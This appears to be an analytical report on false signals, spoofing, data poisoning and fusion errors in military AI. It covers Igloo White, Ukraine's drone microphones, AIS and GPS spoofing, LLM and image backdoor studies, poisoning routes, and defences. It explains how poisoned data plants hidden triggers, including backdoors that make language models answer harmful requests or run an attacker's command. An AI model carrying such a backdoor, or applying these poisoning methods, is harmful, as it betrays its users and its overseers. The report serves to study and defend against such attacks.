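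China's military is working on ways to detect false signals and to produce them. Defense One mentions a 2024 Chinese study of how underwater drones could detect and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. It also describes an article in the military's newspaper that proposes imitating another vehicle's engine vibration to mislead AI.

### Listening for lorries in Laos

During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used a large network of acoustic and ground sensors called Igloo White. From late 1967, it watched the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south. Aircraft dropped more than 20,000 sensors in Laos, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*.

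Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes the main types of sensor. Some microphones hung in the trees from camouflaged parachutes. Seismic sensors buried themselves in the ground like darts and detected vibrations. Aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two computers calculated each convoy's direction and speed. If lorries took a minute to travel between two sensors 400 metres apart, their speed was 24 kilometres an hour, and analysts could predict where they would be next.

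Wind, thunder, rain and frogs caused false alarms in the sensors, but gaps in coverage were harder to notice. In *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, Nalty (2005) explains that sensors could monitor known roads but could not find hidden ones. They also missed the fuel drums that North Vietnam floated down rivers, which made no noise or vibration.

Evidence of deliberate deception is thin. The magazine reports that North Vietnamese troops drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in trees, presumably to fool chemical sensors that detected people. Nalty suggests that they may have played recordings of lorries. The Ho Chi Minh Trail, a website about the route, repeats stories of lorries circling a sensor to imitate a convoy but calls them unverified. A recording might fool a microphone without shaking the ground, so a seismic sensor beside the microphone could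 expose the deception, but a circling lorry would fool both sensors.

The Air Force's claims of lorries destroyed or damaged were probably much less accurate than the sensors. Many officials discounted the claims by about 30 percent, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75 percent.

| Dry season | Air Force claim | Less 30% | Less 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
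| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

North Vietnam imported fewer than 6,000 lorries a year from 1968 to 1970, according to Nalty. General William Momyer, who had commanded the air campaign, later said that claims of lorries hit were at times double the country's stock. Crews had not necessarily invented the excess, because mechanics could repair a damaged lorry and crews could hit it again. But analysts who studied video from the gunships with the most claims could confirm at most half of the hits. Burning vehicles had blinded the cameras, and a hit did not always destroy a lorry. One unit commander suspected that the airborne controllers who directed strikes were "telling commanders what they want to hear".

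The 75 percent discount was arbitrary too. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites the historian Eduard Mark, who found that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force claimed to have destroyed. But imports are weak evidence of losses. Nalty thinks the large orders of 1971 had more to do with preparing the 1972 invasion than with replacing lost trucks.

Estimates of how much cargo got through varied even more. The Air Force first reported that under 12 percent of the cargo that entered Laos in the 1970–71 season got through. Momyer later put the share at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the Pentagon, estimated that more than two-thirds of the cargo sent down the trail reached the battlefield, though his figure was not for that season alone.

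Igloo White's sensors recorded traffic, but people counted the destroyed lorries, and the published totals do not separate sensor-guided strikes from the rest. General Alton Slay, who ran the Air Force's operations there at the end, doubted that anyone could prove the sensor-guided night attacks had destroyed a single lorry. A model that learned tactics from this archive would have fairly good data on where lorries drove but very poor data on which attacks worked.

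### Ukraine's microphones

Ukraine's listening networks have an easier target in the Shahed, a Russian attack drone of Iranian design that is slow and has a loud engine. In Defense One's *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024), US General James Hecker describes how two engineers began the Sky Fortress network by mounting a microphone and a mobile phone on a pole. A central computer combines the detections and sends the drone's route to teams with anti-aircraft guns. Petrov's *Ukraine conflict* identifies the organisation behind Sky Fortress as a Ukrainian non-governmental group.

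Hecker put the network at about 9,500 sensors costing $400 to $500 each, or under $5 million in all. In Euromaidan Press' *“It’s crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine’s cheap acoustic sensor system*, NATO's Tom Goffus put the cost of covering the whole country up to an altitude of 1,000 metres at no more than €50 million. This much higher figure may include more than the sensors. An engineer at Sky Fortress told UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress* that NATO was funding another 15,000 sensors.

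The best-known performance figure also comes from Hecker, who said that the system helped Ukraine shoot down 80 of 84 drones in a single attack. This was the result of the whole air defence, so it does not show how many drones the microphones detected or how often they raised a false alarm.

*Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), from NSATU, NATO's assistance command for Ukraine, repeats the figure. But the paper was drafted with AI tools and lists Defense One among its sources, so it does not independently confirm the figure. It is also inconsistent, stating that Sky Fortress has about 14,000 sensors but that full coverage requires an expansion to around 12,500. National totals need caution as well because, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026), the previous accounting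 method let drones drop out of the statistics when they crossed from one region to another.

Sound travels slowly enough that a fast target can get much closer to a microphone before its noise arrives. Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s FENEK acoustic system now detects cruise missiles* reports that the maker of FENEK, another Ukrainian system, gives its range as three kilometres for Shahed-type drones and five for cruise missiles. At 340 metres a second, sound takes almost nine seconds to cover three kilometres. A drone approaching at 50 metres a second is then still about 2.6 kilometres away and will reach the microphone in 51 seconds. A missile flying at 222 metres a second covers most of its five kilometres before the sound arrives, and reaches the microphone about eight seconds later. One microphone is therefore of little use against a missile, though a network can warn places further along its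 path.

Russia can also avoid the microphones by flying its drones higher. Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* reports a 2025 analysis that found Shaheds had moved to higher altitudes and were arriving in swarms with radar decoys. A microphone that can hear a drone three kilometres away in any direction covers a circle almost three kilometres in radius for low-flying drones. For drones at 2,500 metres, the radius shrinks to √(3² − 2.5²), or 1.7 kilometres, and the area falls by about 70 percent. NSATU warns that physical decoys can mislead the networks too. A cheap drone with a Shahed's engine and no warhead would sound like a Shahed.

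### What a ship's broadcast contains

Large ships must carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their position by radio every few seconds so that others can avoid them. Aircraft have a similar system. An AIS message looks like a sensor reading, but people supply much of it:

| Part of the message | Origin | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Identity number, name, type of ship | An installer or the crew enters it | Typing error, or an identity borrowed from another ship |
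| Destination, draught, status | The crew updates it for each voyage | The crew forgets, or lies |
| Position, speed, course | A satellite-navigation receiver | Someone jams or spoofs the signals, or the crew feeds in invented positions |

Ordinary AIS messages carry no digital signature, so a receiver accepts any message in the right format. A forger can therefore invent a voyage without going near the ship. Tracking websites collect data from many volunteers' receivers, so a forger can also send them a false feed without transmitting a radio signal.

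Software can catch crude fake position broadcasts by checking whether a ship could have made the journey. If two messages sent ten seconds apart give positions 30 kilometres apart, the ship would have had to travel at 10,800 kilometres an hour. A patient forger will create a smooth track at a normal speed, which only outside evidence can expose.

### Warships that were somewhere else

On the night of 18 June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa and sailing to within two nautical miles of Sevastopol, Russia's naval base in occupied Crimea. But the naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported in USNI News that live webcams had shown both ships at the quay in Odesa all night. Five days later Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said that its forces had fired warning shots. Anyone relying on AIS alone would have recorded the false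 approach as well as the real one.

Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at the environmental group SkyTruth, showed that same year that the case was part of a pattern. He identified features that distinguished false tracks of Swedish warships from genuine ones, then searched a worldwide AIS archive for those features. He found nearly 100 sets of suspicious messages, almost all for naval vessels. In September 2020, for example, AIS messages placed the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other ships in formation, heading for the Irish Sea, but a satellite image of the area showed empty water. The carrier is about 280 metres long, so it would span 28 pixels even in an image with 10-metre pixels. Bergman could not establish who had made the tracks.

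Analysts can make the same comparison through cloud with satellite radar, which shows a steel ship as a bright spot against dark water. Software estimates where each broadcasting ship should have been at the moment of the image and looks for a spot there. Because radar misplaces moving objects, the software may have to search several hundred metres around that position. If it finds no spot, the ship's track may be false. Any spot that matches no track is a ship that isn't broadcasting. Satellites pass only at intervals, so this check misses a false track that starts and ends between two passes.

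### False satellite signals

An honest crew can also broadcast a false position. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. These signals are so weak at the ground that a modest transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or replace them with false ones (spoofing). Jamming usually leaves the receiver without a position, which the crew notices, whereas spoofing gives it a wrong position that looks normal.

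The number of ships affected helps to identify the cause. In June 2017, at least 20 ships in the Black Sea reported positions at or near an airport on the Russian coast. Twenty crews are unlikely to have falsified their positions in the same way, so GPS spoofing was the better explanation. If only one tanker in an area has an implausible track, analysts have more reason to suspect its crew.

Interference has become common near conflicts. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. Six countries around the Baltic told the UN's aviation agency that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. At sea, the tracking company Windward counted about 970 affected ships a day in and around the Gulf after Israel and Iran began fighting in June 2025.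 The Baltic and Gulf figures include jamming as well as spoofing, so the figures are not all directly comparable. Counts based on broadcasts from ships and aircraft also miss interference in places that traffic avoids.

Europe's Galileo satellites began an authentication service in 2025 that lets suitable receivers check whether navigation data came from the satellites. The service makes spoofing harder but does not protect against jamming, and many ships still have older receivers that cannot use it. It also would not have exposed the false voyage to Sevastopol, because whoever invented that track did not need to spoof either ship's receiver.

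## Can an adversary poison the training data?

In data poisoning, an adversary deliberately introduces errors into training data to change what a model learns. Such errors can also be unintentional, as when a warship switches off its transponder and a recording of its sound gets the wrong label. Researchers have successfully poisoned models many times in the laboratory. The main obstacle to poisoning a military model is getting the false data into a guarded collection.

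### What poisoning can do

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse at everything. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes a 2018 experiment on a model that calculates doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Poisoned records changed three-quarters of patients' doses by an average of 93 percent. A model that forecasts engine failures also predicts numbers from old records, so it could be vulnerable in the same way. But general damage lowers the model's test score, which gives developers a reason to investigate.

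An attacker may instead want the model to make one particular mistake, such as classifying one type of launcher as a lorry, and get everything else right. Developers would notice only if they tested the model on correctly labelled pictures of that launcher.

A backdoor is even harder to find. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of tanks labelled "tank", and an attacker adds 20 pictures of tanks with a white diamond on the turret, labelled "lorry". Training pushes the model to match all 1,020 labels, and the easiest way is usually to learn that a white diamond means "lorry". The attacker can leave this trigger off its tanks for years, then paint it on the night before an attack.

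In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg poisoned the training data of a road-sign model so that it read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. When they retrained the model on Swedish signs, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by about 25 percent.

An attacker can poison training data without using false labels. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, matches data poisoning to five categories in the American NIST taxonomy, two of which are "clean-label". In a clean-label attack, the adversary alters the pictures but leaves every label correct, so an inspector who checks only the labels will find nothing wrong.

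### Why a normal test can miss a backdoor

Researchers use three numbers to describe a backdoor. The poisoned share is the share of training examples that are poisoned, about 2 percent in the tank example above. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants.

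Let A be the clean accuracy, S the attack success rate and q the share of test pictures that happen to contain the trigger. If the model correctly identifies every triggered picture on which the backdoor fails, then

test score = (1 − q) × A + q × (1 − S).

If the test set contains no triggers, the attack success rate has no effect on the score. Even if five of 10,000 test pictures happened to contain the trigger, a white diamond, a model with 95 percent clean accuracy and a 90 percent attack success rate would score 94.96 percent. That drop of 0.04 points would be too small to prompt an investigation.

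Backdoored networks can classify clean images almost as accurately as unpoisoned ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested 12 kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. As a control, they removed random images from the poisoned training sets and trained networks on the rest. These networks classified 94.58 percent of clean images correctly on average, compared with 94.97 percent for a network trained on unpoisoned data. The backdoor triggers worked 93.56 percent of the time.

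### The 250-document study

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share. That would be impractical with large language models, which learn from so much text that even 0.1 percent of it would be too much to plant.

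Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few to create this backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

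The team also tested fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model with a smaller set of examples. The backdoor made a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Success again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000. These tests are closer to military practice, because defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models, according to Hershkovitz.

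The study does not show that 250 documents could sabotage a military model. Its main backdoor only made models produce gibberish, which a user would notice at once. The researchers added the documents to the training data themselves, so they did not test whether an outsider could do so. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

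Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

These models all handled text, but target recognition uses images. Yang and colleagues planted working backdoors in image models by poisoning between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training images, or as few as 50 out of 50,000. They did not test whether 50 poisoned images would still be enough in a dataset the size of Ukraine's 5 million battlefield frames.

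### Backdoors that do more than produce gibberish

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make a model download and run an attacker's program. They trained models of three sizes on text that was 0.1 percent poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out commands on a computer.

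The backdoor survived the clean training. One trigger was a type of file path that could appear in a user's ordinary request. With this trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of the test requests, compared with 51.9 percent for the middle model and 13.1 percent for the smallest. With the other trigger, a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant, the largest model reached only 10.5 percent. Before the agent training, poisoned models of the largest size averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, and an unpoisoned model of the same size averaged 58.3 percent.

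The backdoor may be less dependable than the 92.7 percent figure suggests. If a trigger worked on 8 percent of single tries, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent tries would be 1 − 0.92³², or about 93 percent. An 8 percent success rate would be enough for an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger, but not for one who needs to hide a particular tank at a particular time.

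This backdoor also seems to need many more poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoned share to 0.0005 percent (2,500 documents), the rare trigger worked at least once on 1.4 percent of requests in a single training run. The main experiments used 200 times that share, or roughly 500,000 documents.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether poisoned training text could make models generally favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. With 0.1 percent of the training text poisoned, their largest model favoured the attacker's choice 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to under three.

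After the later training, larger models kept more of Hu and colleagues' backdoor but less of Graf and colleagues' bias. The two studies used different models and training methods, so the comparison is loose. The difference may arise because clean training data seldom contains a rare trigger and so does little to correct the response to it, whereas a general bias affects ordinary answers, which clean training reshapes. If so, a hidden trigger may survive later training better than propaganda does.

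### Ways into the data

An attacker's options depend on where the developers get their data.

| Source | Access an attacker needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Permission to post on pages that developers collect | Most posts never reach a training set |
| Public images | Control of a web address on a list that developers download | Developers can detect a replaced file |
| Bought datasets | A position at the seller or one of its suppliers | The buyer may inspect samples |
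| Contracted labellers | A job at the labelling firm, or a bribed employee | Other people may label or review the same images |
| Insiders | A trusted post near the data or the training software | Vetting, access logs and the risk of arrest |
| Captured or planted documents | A way to leave papers or files where the army will find them | Analysts may suspect a trick |
| Shared sensor archives | A contributor's account, or a scene staged for the sensors | Other contributors may have conflicting data |
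| Retrieval stores | Permission to add or edit a document that the model looks up | Deleting the document usually ends the effect |

Public text is the easiest data to reach but the hardest to poison precisely. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a false comment under a web article would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4 percent of pages in a large web archive. They planted nothing on live sites, but in simulations 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13 percent, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Automated accounts could attempt that many, but the chance may be lower than estimated because some sites block such accounts.

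Image collections have a different weakness, because many are only lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pictures. Hershkovitz describes a paper by Carlini and colleagues (2023), *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, which found that some of these addresses had expired and were for sale. For about $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01 percent of a collection, or 40,000 pictures in a collection of 400 million.

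Labellers and insiders can do more precise damage because they see the data and sometimes choose its labels. The crowd workers who labelled images for Project Maven did not know that their client was the military, so an enemy would have had trouble working out whom to bribe. An insider at the developer, by contrast, would know which dataset mattered.

Planting false documents is an old method of deception. In 1943 British officers put false invasion plans on a corpse and let it wash ashore in Spain, where German intelligence obtained copies and believed them. An army that loads captured papers into a retrieval store, a set of documents that a language model searches before it answers, could spread such a forgery to every analyst who asks a related question. The attacker does not have to change the model. But if the army later trains a new model on those answers, deleting the document will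 no longer be enough to remove the false information.

Classified systems block the easiest ways to poison training data. In a 2024 talk covered in Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*, Jennifer Swanson, who oversaw the US Army's data and software, proposed training the military's language models on verified data inside a secure network. An outsider could not post anything there, but outside material still gets in. Developers may start from a public model that already contains a backdoor. Images of enemy equipment show what the enemy chose to display, and contractors handle data before it reaches the secure network.

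### Russia's Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of more than 180 websites that pose as news outlets and spread pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Hershkovitz reports that investigators have found more than 1,900 links to these sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Almost four-fifths of the links were in the Russian edition (922) and the Ukrainian edition (580).

Hershkovitz states as fact that the network "successfully poisons AI training data". The links show that the network's material reached a source many developers use to train their models, but not that it got through the developers' filters or changed any model.

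Tests of how often chatbots repeat disinformation have produced very different figures. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about 33 percent of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. Most of these references appeared in answers to narrow questions that few reliable outlets had covered.

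The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, because NewsGuard asked about specific falsehoods that the network had spread. Its result is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, so they can repeat a Pravda article that was never in their training data. Developers could fix that by blocking the network's sites from search results, but removing a falsehood learned in training might require retraining the model. Neither test could separate falsehoods learned in training from those found through search, and newer chatbots have since replaced the ones tested.

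An intelligence service that uses a language model to summarise foreign news has the same problem with obscure topics. If the only articles about a skirmish in a small village come from Pravda sites, even an accurate summary will repeat their false claims.

### How practical is an attack on a military system?

Hershkovitz argues that data poisoning is a practical method, "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability," and that it takes few resources to carry out but many to detect. Four cases illustrate the argument, none involving a military system. One is the Pravda network. Another is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations in 2016 and began posting racist messages within 16 hours, after users sent it abuse. The other two, the warfarin model and the work on Wikipedia and image collections, are demonstrations by researchers.

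Hershkovitz's chapter on armed forces describes what poisoning could do to target recognition, supply and maintenance, but reports no incident. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful attacker would keep quiet, and the victim might mistake the damage for ordinary drift or keep the discovery classified.

Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than the primer suggests. The primer cites Souly and colleagues for the claim that a few hundred samples can plant backdoors that persist through fine-tuning, but they say they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic later training. It also presents the stop-sign sticker experiment by Eykholt and colleagues as an illustration of latent poisoning, but the stickers fooled a finished model that had not been poisoned.

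More sceptical assessments stress the difficulty of access. Anthropic says attackers were already limited mainly by their ability to get material into a training set, not by how many documents they could write. It considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to act first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the research organisation RAND, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implied. Hershkovitz lists the report as a source for the military chapter but does not mention this conclusion. However, the report is mostly about deceiving finished models, not poisoning their training data.

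The defender has an advantage only if someone inspects the data. In 2024 Swanson said, "I don't think our data is poisoned now", but did not say how anyone could know. The Army was still working out how to develop and update its AI models securely. It had asked perhaps a hundred companies how they did this, and few had an answer.

Hu and colleagues have since strengthened Hershkovitz's case by showing that a harmful backdoor can survive training on clean data. The threat is therefore more than theoretical for language models trained on public text. But an attacker would probably need an insider or a compromised supplier to poison a target recognition model trained on an army's own footage, and a spy with that much access might prefer to steal the model.

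### A proposal to poison adversaries' data

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, Major Aaron Conti, an American military lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI. The article is a proposal in Conti's own name and describes no operation that the United States has carried out, although some outlets presented it as a description of existing practice.

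Conti would poison an adversary's training data under the legal authority for covert action, which requires the president's approval and notice to Congress. An enemy drone trained on corrupted pictures might misidentify American vehicles. Conti considers recruiting an engineer inside the adversary's programme the most effective method, but also the most difficult and dangerous. Poisoning could be useful even if the model still worked, because commanders who suspected tampering might stop trusting their software.

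The article acknowledges that adversaries could respond in kind, and that the United States is particularly exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. If a poisoned weapon killed civilians, its owner could blame Washington. The article also acknowledges that the attacker would struggle to know whether the operation had worked. The enemy may discard the poisoned pictures, retrain the model or replace it, and the attacker usually cannot test the result before a battle. A commander who sent tanks forward under a painted diamond could not be sure the backdoor still existed.

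### Defences

The US government's main advice on the subject is the 2025 guidance on AI data security from the NSA and its partners. It recommends that organisations record where data came from, restrict who can change them, and use digital signatures and file fingerprints (short codes that change if a file does) to detect alterations. If a list of web addresses for images includes the fingerprint of each original image, a developer can reject any that someone has since replaced.

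These measures protect data only after collection, so a deliberately mislabelled picture can have a valid fingerprint and a complete history. But if investigators catch a dishonest labeller, developers can use provenance records to find and remove the images that person handled without discarding the whole collection. Graf and colleagues also suggest using provenance in filters, for example by treating readers' comments separately from the articles above them.

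Screening means checking for suspicious examples before training. Simple statistical checks can find crude label changes, such as a tank labelled "lorry" among hundreds of similar pictures labelled "tank". These checks may also discard rare but genuine examples, such as the only photographs of a new launcher. Hershkovitz says many detectors do little better than chance when less than 1 percent of the data is poisoned.

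Yang and colleagues got much better results by using 30 trusted images per category that they knew to be clean. Their method first trains a network on the suspect data. For each suspect image, it then blends the network's internal descriptions of the trusted images in the same category to match the suspect image's description as closely as possible. The part that the blend cannot reproduce varies among clean images but tends to be the same in images poisoned with the same trigger. On three collections of small everyday pictures, the method caught more than 99.5 percent of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged under 2 percent of clean ones. Each of the eight rival methods failed against at least one attack in every collection.

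The false alarms could still remove too many clean images. On CIFAR-10, the method's false-alarm rate averages 1.96 percent. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, that rate means discarding about 970 clean images along with the 500 poisoned ones. The method normally removes images only from the category flagged as poisoned, which in CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 genuine images, so nearly a fifth of them would be lost. An army with few pictures of an enemy launcher could not easily spare that large a share. It may also lack 30 trustworthy pictures of the launcher, particularly if all its pictures come from the same archive.

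Audits examine the finished model instead, which is useful when a buyer cannot see the training data. One technique searches for the smallest change that makes the model give the same answer to many pictures. If adding a tiny patch makes the model label every picture "lorry", the patch may be a trigger. The search takes a lot of computing and works best on small, fixed triggers. It could easily miss a trigger like the file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where the backdoor also responded to paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text.

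DARPA has funded ways to test such defences. Its GARD programme, which began in 2020, produced free software for running the same attacks against different models and defences. SABER, announced in 2025, is meant to build a team that attacks AI-enabled military vehicles under realistic conditions, and DARPA lists data poisoning among the threats it covers. Such a team can plant a harmless backdoor without telling the developers and see whether they find it. This tests a defence more directly than checking a model that may never have been poisoned and finding nothing wrong.

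Some poisoned data may get past every check, so Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what a model can do. Software or a person can review each command before an agent runs it, regardless of what triggered it. This works well against their backdoor because a command to download and run an unknown program looks dangerous. It would be less effective for target recognition, because a report of a lorry on a road looks normal and a reviewer would need independent evidence to discover that the vehicle was a tank.

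## Does combining sources correct their errors?

An analyst who doubts a report of a lorry on a road can look for a second source. Data fusion does this on a large scale by combining several sources into one picture of an object, and it is a main purpose of software such as Maven. Fusion can correct an error if at least one source does not share it. If every source shares the error, the combined picture is still wrong but looks better supported.

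### Matching records, then weighing them

Fusion starts with deciding which records describe the same object, usually from position, time and description. Suppose an informant reports an arms store within 200 metres of a point in a town with 500 buildings per square kilometre. About 63 buildings lie within that distance. If an analyst attaches the report to the wrong one, a true report becomes false evidence about that building, and a van parked outside it may then seem to confirm the report.

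The next step is to work out how much each record should change the conclusion. Bayes's rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is if the site is military than if it is civilian. Suppose a site has a 10 percent chance of being military, or odds of 1 to 9, and each report has a likelihood ratio of nine.

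| Evidence | Odds that the site is military | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three independent reports | 81 to 1 | 99% |
| One report and any number of copies | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Counting copies as new reports also makes an error harder to correct. Suppose a new picture shows something 20 times more likely to appear at a civilian site than at a military one. After one report, the picture lowers the probability that the site is military from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If software has counted that report and two copies as three reports, the same picture leaves the probability at 80 percent.

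Most sources are neither copies nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for estimates of a quantity, such as a number of troops, whose errors follow bell curves of equal width. If ρ is the correlation between any two errors (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), then k estimates are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are still worth slightly less than two.

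Engineers often do not know how strongly the sources' errors are correlated. Covariance intersection is a cautious rule for combining estimates that never assigns the result more precision than the worst possible correlation would justify. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance (the average squared error) of 1. Treating them as independent would give a combined variance of 0.5, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. The drawback is that the rule does not count agreement as extra evidence even when the two sources really are independent. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) advises engineers to keep comparing a system's estimated errors with its actual ones, because a persistent gap may reveal an overlooked correlation.

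### How one source becomes several

*State Estimation* (2026) describes two systems that keep exchanging a single estimate and treat each reply as new evidence. Their stated uncertainty shrinks to zero without any new measurements. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that an exact solution requires each system to track where every piece of information came from, so that it can discount what both already have.

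Intelligence officers call the human version circular reporting. The Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die* traces a case from before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Between October 2001 and March 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA material for three reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq uranium. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued its own report on the deal. In October 2002, an Italian journalist took copies of the supposed contract to the US embassy in Rome, where they entered American channels again.

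The newspaper concluded that these seemingly independent reports all rested on forged documents that a former Italian spy was trying to sell. A US intelligence official told the newspaper that nobody had realised this was "the same bad information coming in different doors". Some analysts had also thought the contract fitted earlier intelligence about an Iraqi ambassador's trip to Niger in 1999. Such a match is weak evidence that the contract was genuine, because a forger can include true details.

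Checking the documents against outside facts worked much better than counting reports. The CIA noticed that the contract listed a Friday as a Wednesday. An official at the UN's nuclear agency searched Google and found that a letter dated 2000 cited Niger's 1965 constitution, which the country had replaced in 1999. Britain maintained that it had more than one source for its claim about African uranium, and a parliamentary report found its analysis credible. But Britain did not share the intelligence with the CIA, so American analysts could not tell how many separate sources Britain had.

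Judgments about different subjects can also depend on the same source. Curveball's fabricated reports of biological laboratories made some American analysts more confident that Iraq had chemical weapons too.

Sources can also depend on each other in ways that a search for repeated text would miss. An analyst's note, a model's detection and a mark on a map may all come from one satellite picture, but a fusion program could count them as three sources. An analyst who has read in the file that a building is a barracks may interpret an ambiguous yard in the picture as a parade ground. That label then goes back into the file as apparent confirmation that the building is a barracks.

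Commanders also point sensors at places that earlier reports mentioned. The new pictures are real evidence, but the more often a place is photographed, the more likely it is to look suspicious at least once by chance. If an innocent compound has a 5 percent chance of looking suspicious on any given day, independent of other days, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 days is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If an analyst files only the suspicious picture, it will seem to corroborate the earlier report, even though such a picture was likely to turn up by chance.

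Two warning signs may have the same innocent cause. The Israeli intelligence commander's book mentioned frequent changes of phone or address as clues that someone is a militant. Just Security notes that civilians in Gaza often change numbers because they have lost their phones or service in the fighting. Fighting also drives people from their homes, so a displaced civilian may show both signs because of the war. A system that treats the signs as independent will count their shared cause as two separate pieces of evidence that the person is a militant.

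### Raven Sentry's forecasts in Afghanistan

In 2019 and 2020, intelligence staff at NATO's headquarters in Kabul worked with commercial engineers on Raven Sentry, a system that forecast insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. As American troops left, the staff wanted warnings that did not depend on many people on the ground. Thomas Spahr, a US Army colonel who served on that staff, described the project in the journal *Parameters* in 2024.

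Raven Sentry's human-reported inputs included databases of past attacks, news stories and social media posts. Its sensor inputs included commercial satellite images and weather data. The model learned, for example, that attacks were more likely in dry weather above 4°C and with little moonlight.

The Economist reported that the system was about 70 percent accurate by October 2020, meaning that when it gave its highest probability of an attack, 80 to 90 percent, an attack followed about 70 percent of the time. Spahr thought the system performed similarly to human analysts, but much faster. The test compared live forecasts with later events, which is better than reusing old data, but the accuracy figure leaves out attacks that came without a warning. The figure is also hard to judge without knowing how common attacks were. If a province suffers an attack in 60 percent of two-week periods, a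 system that always predicted one would be right 60 percent of the time.

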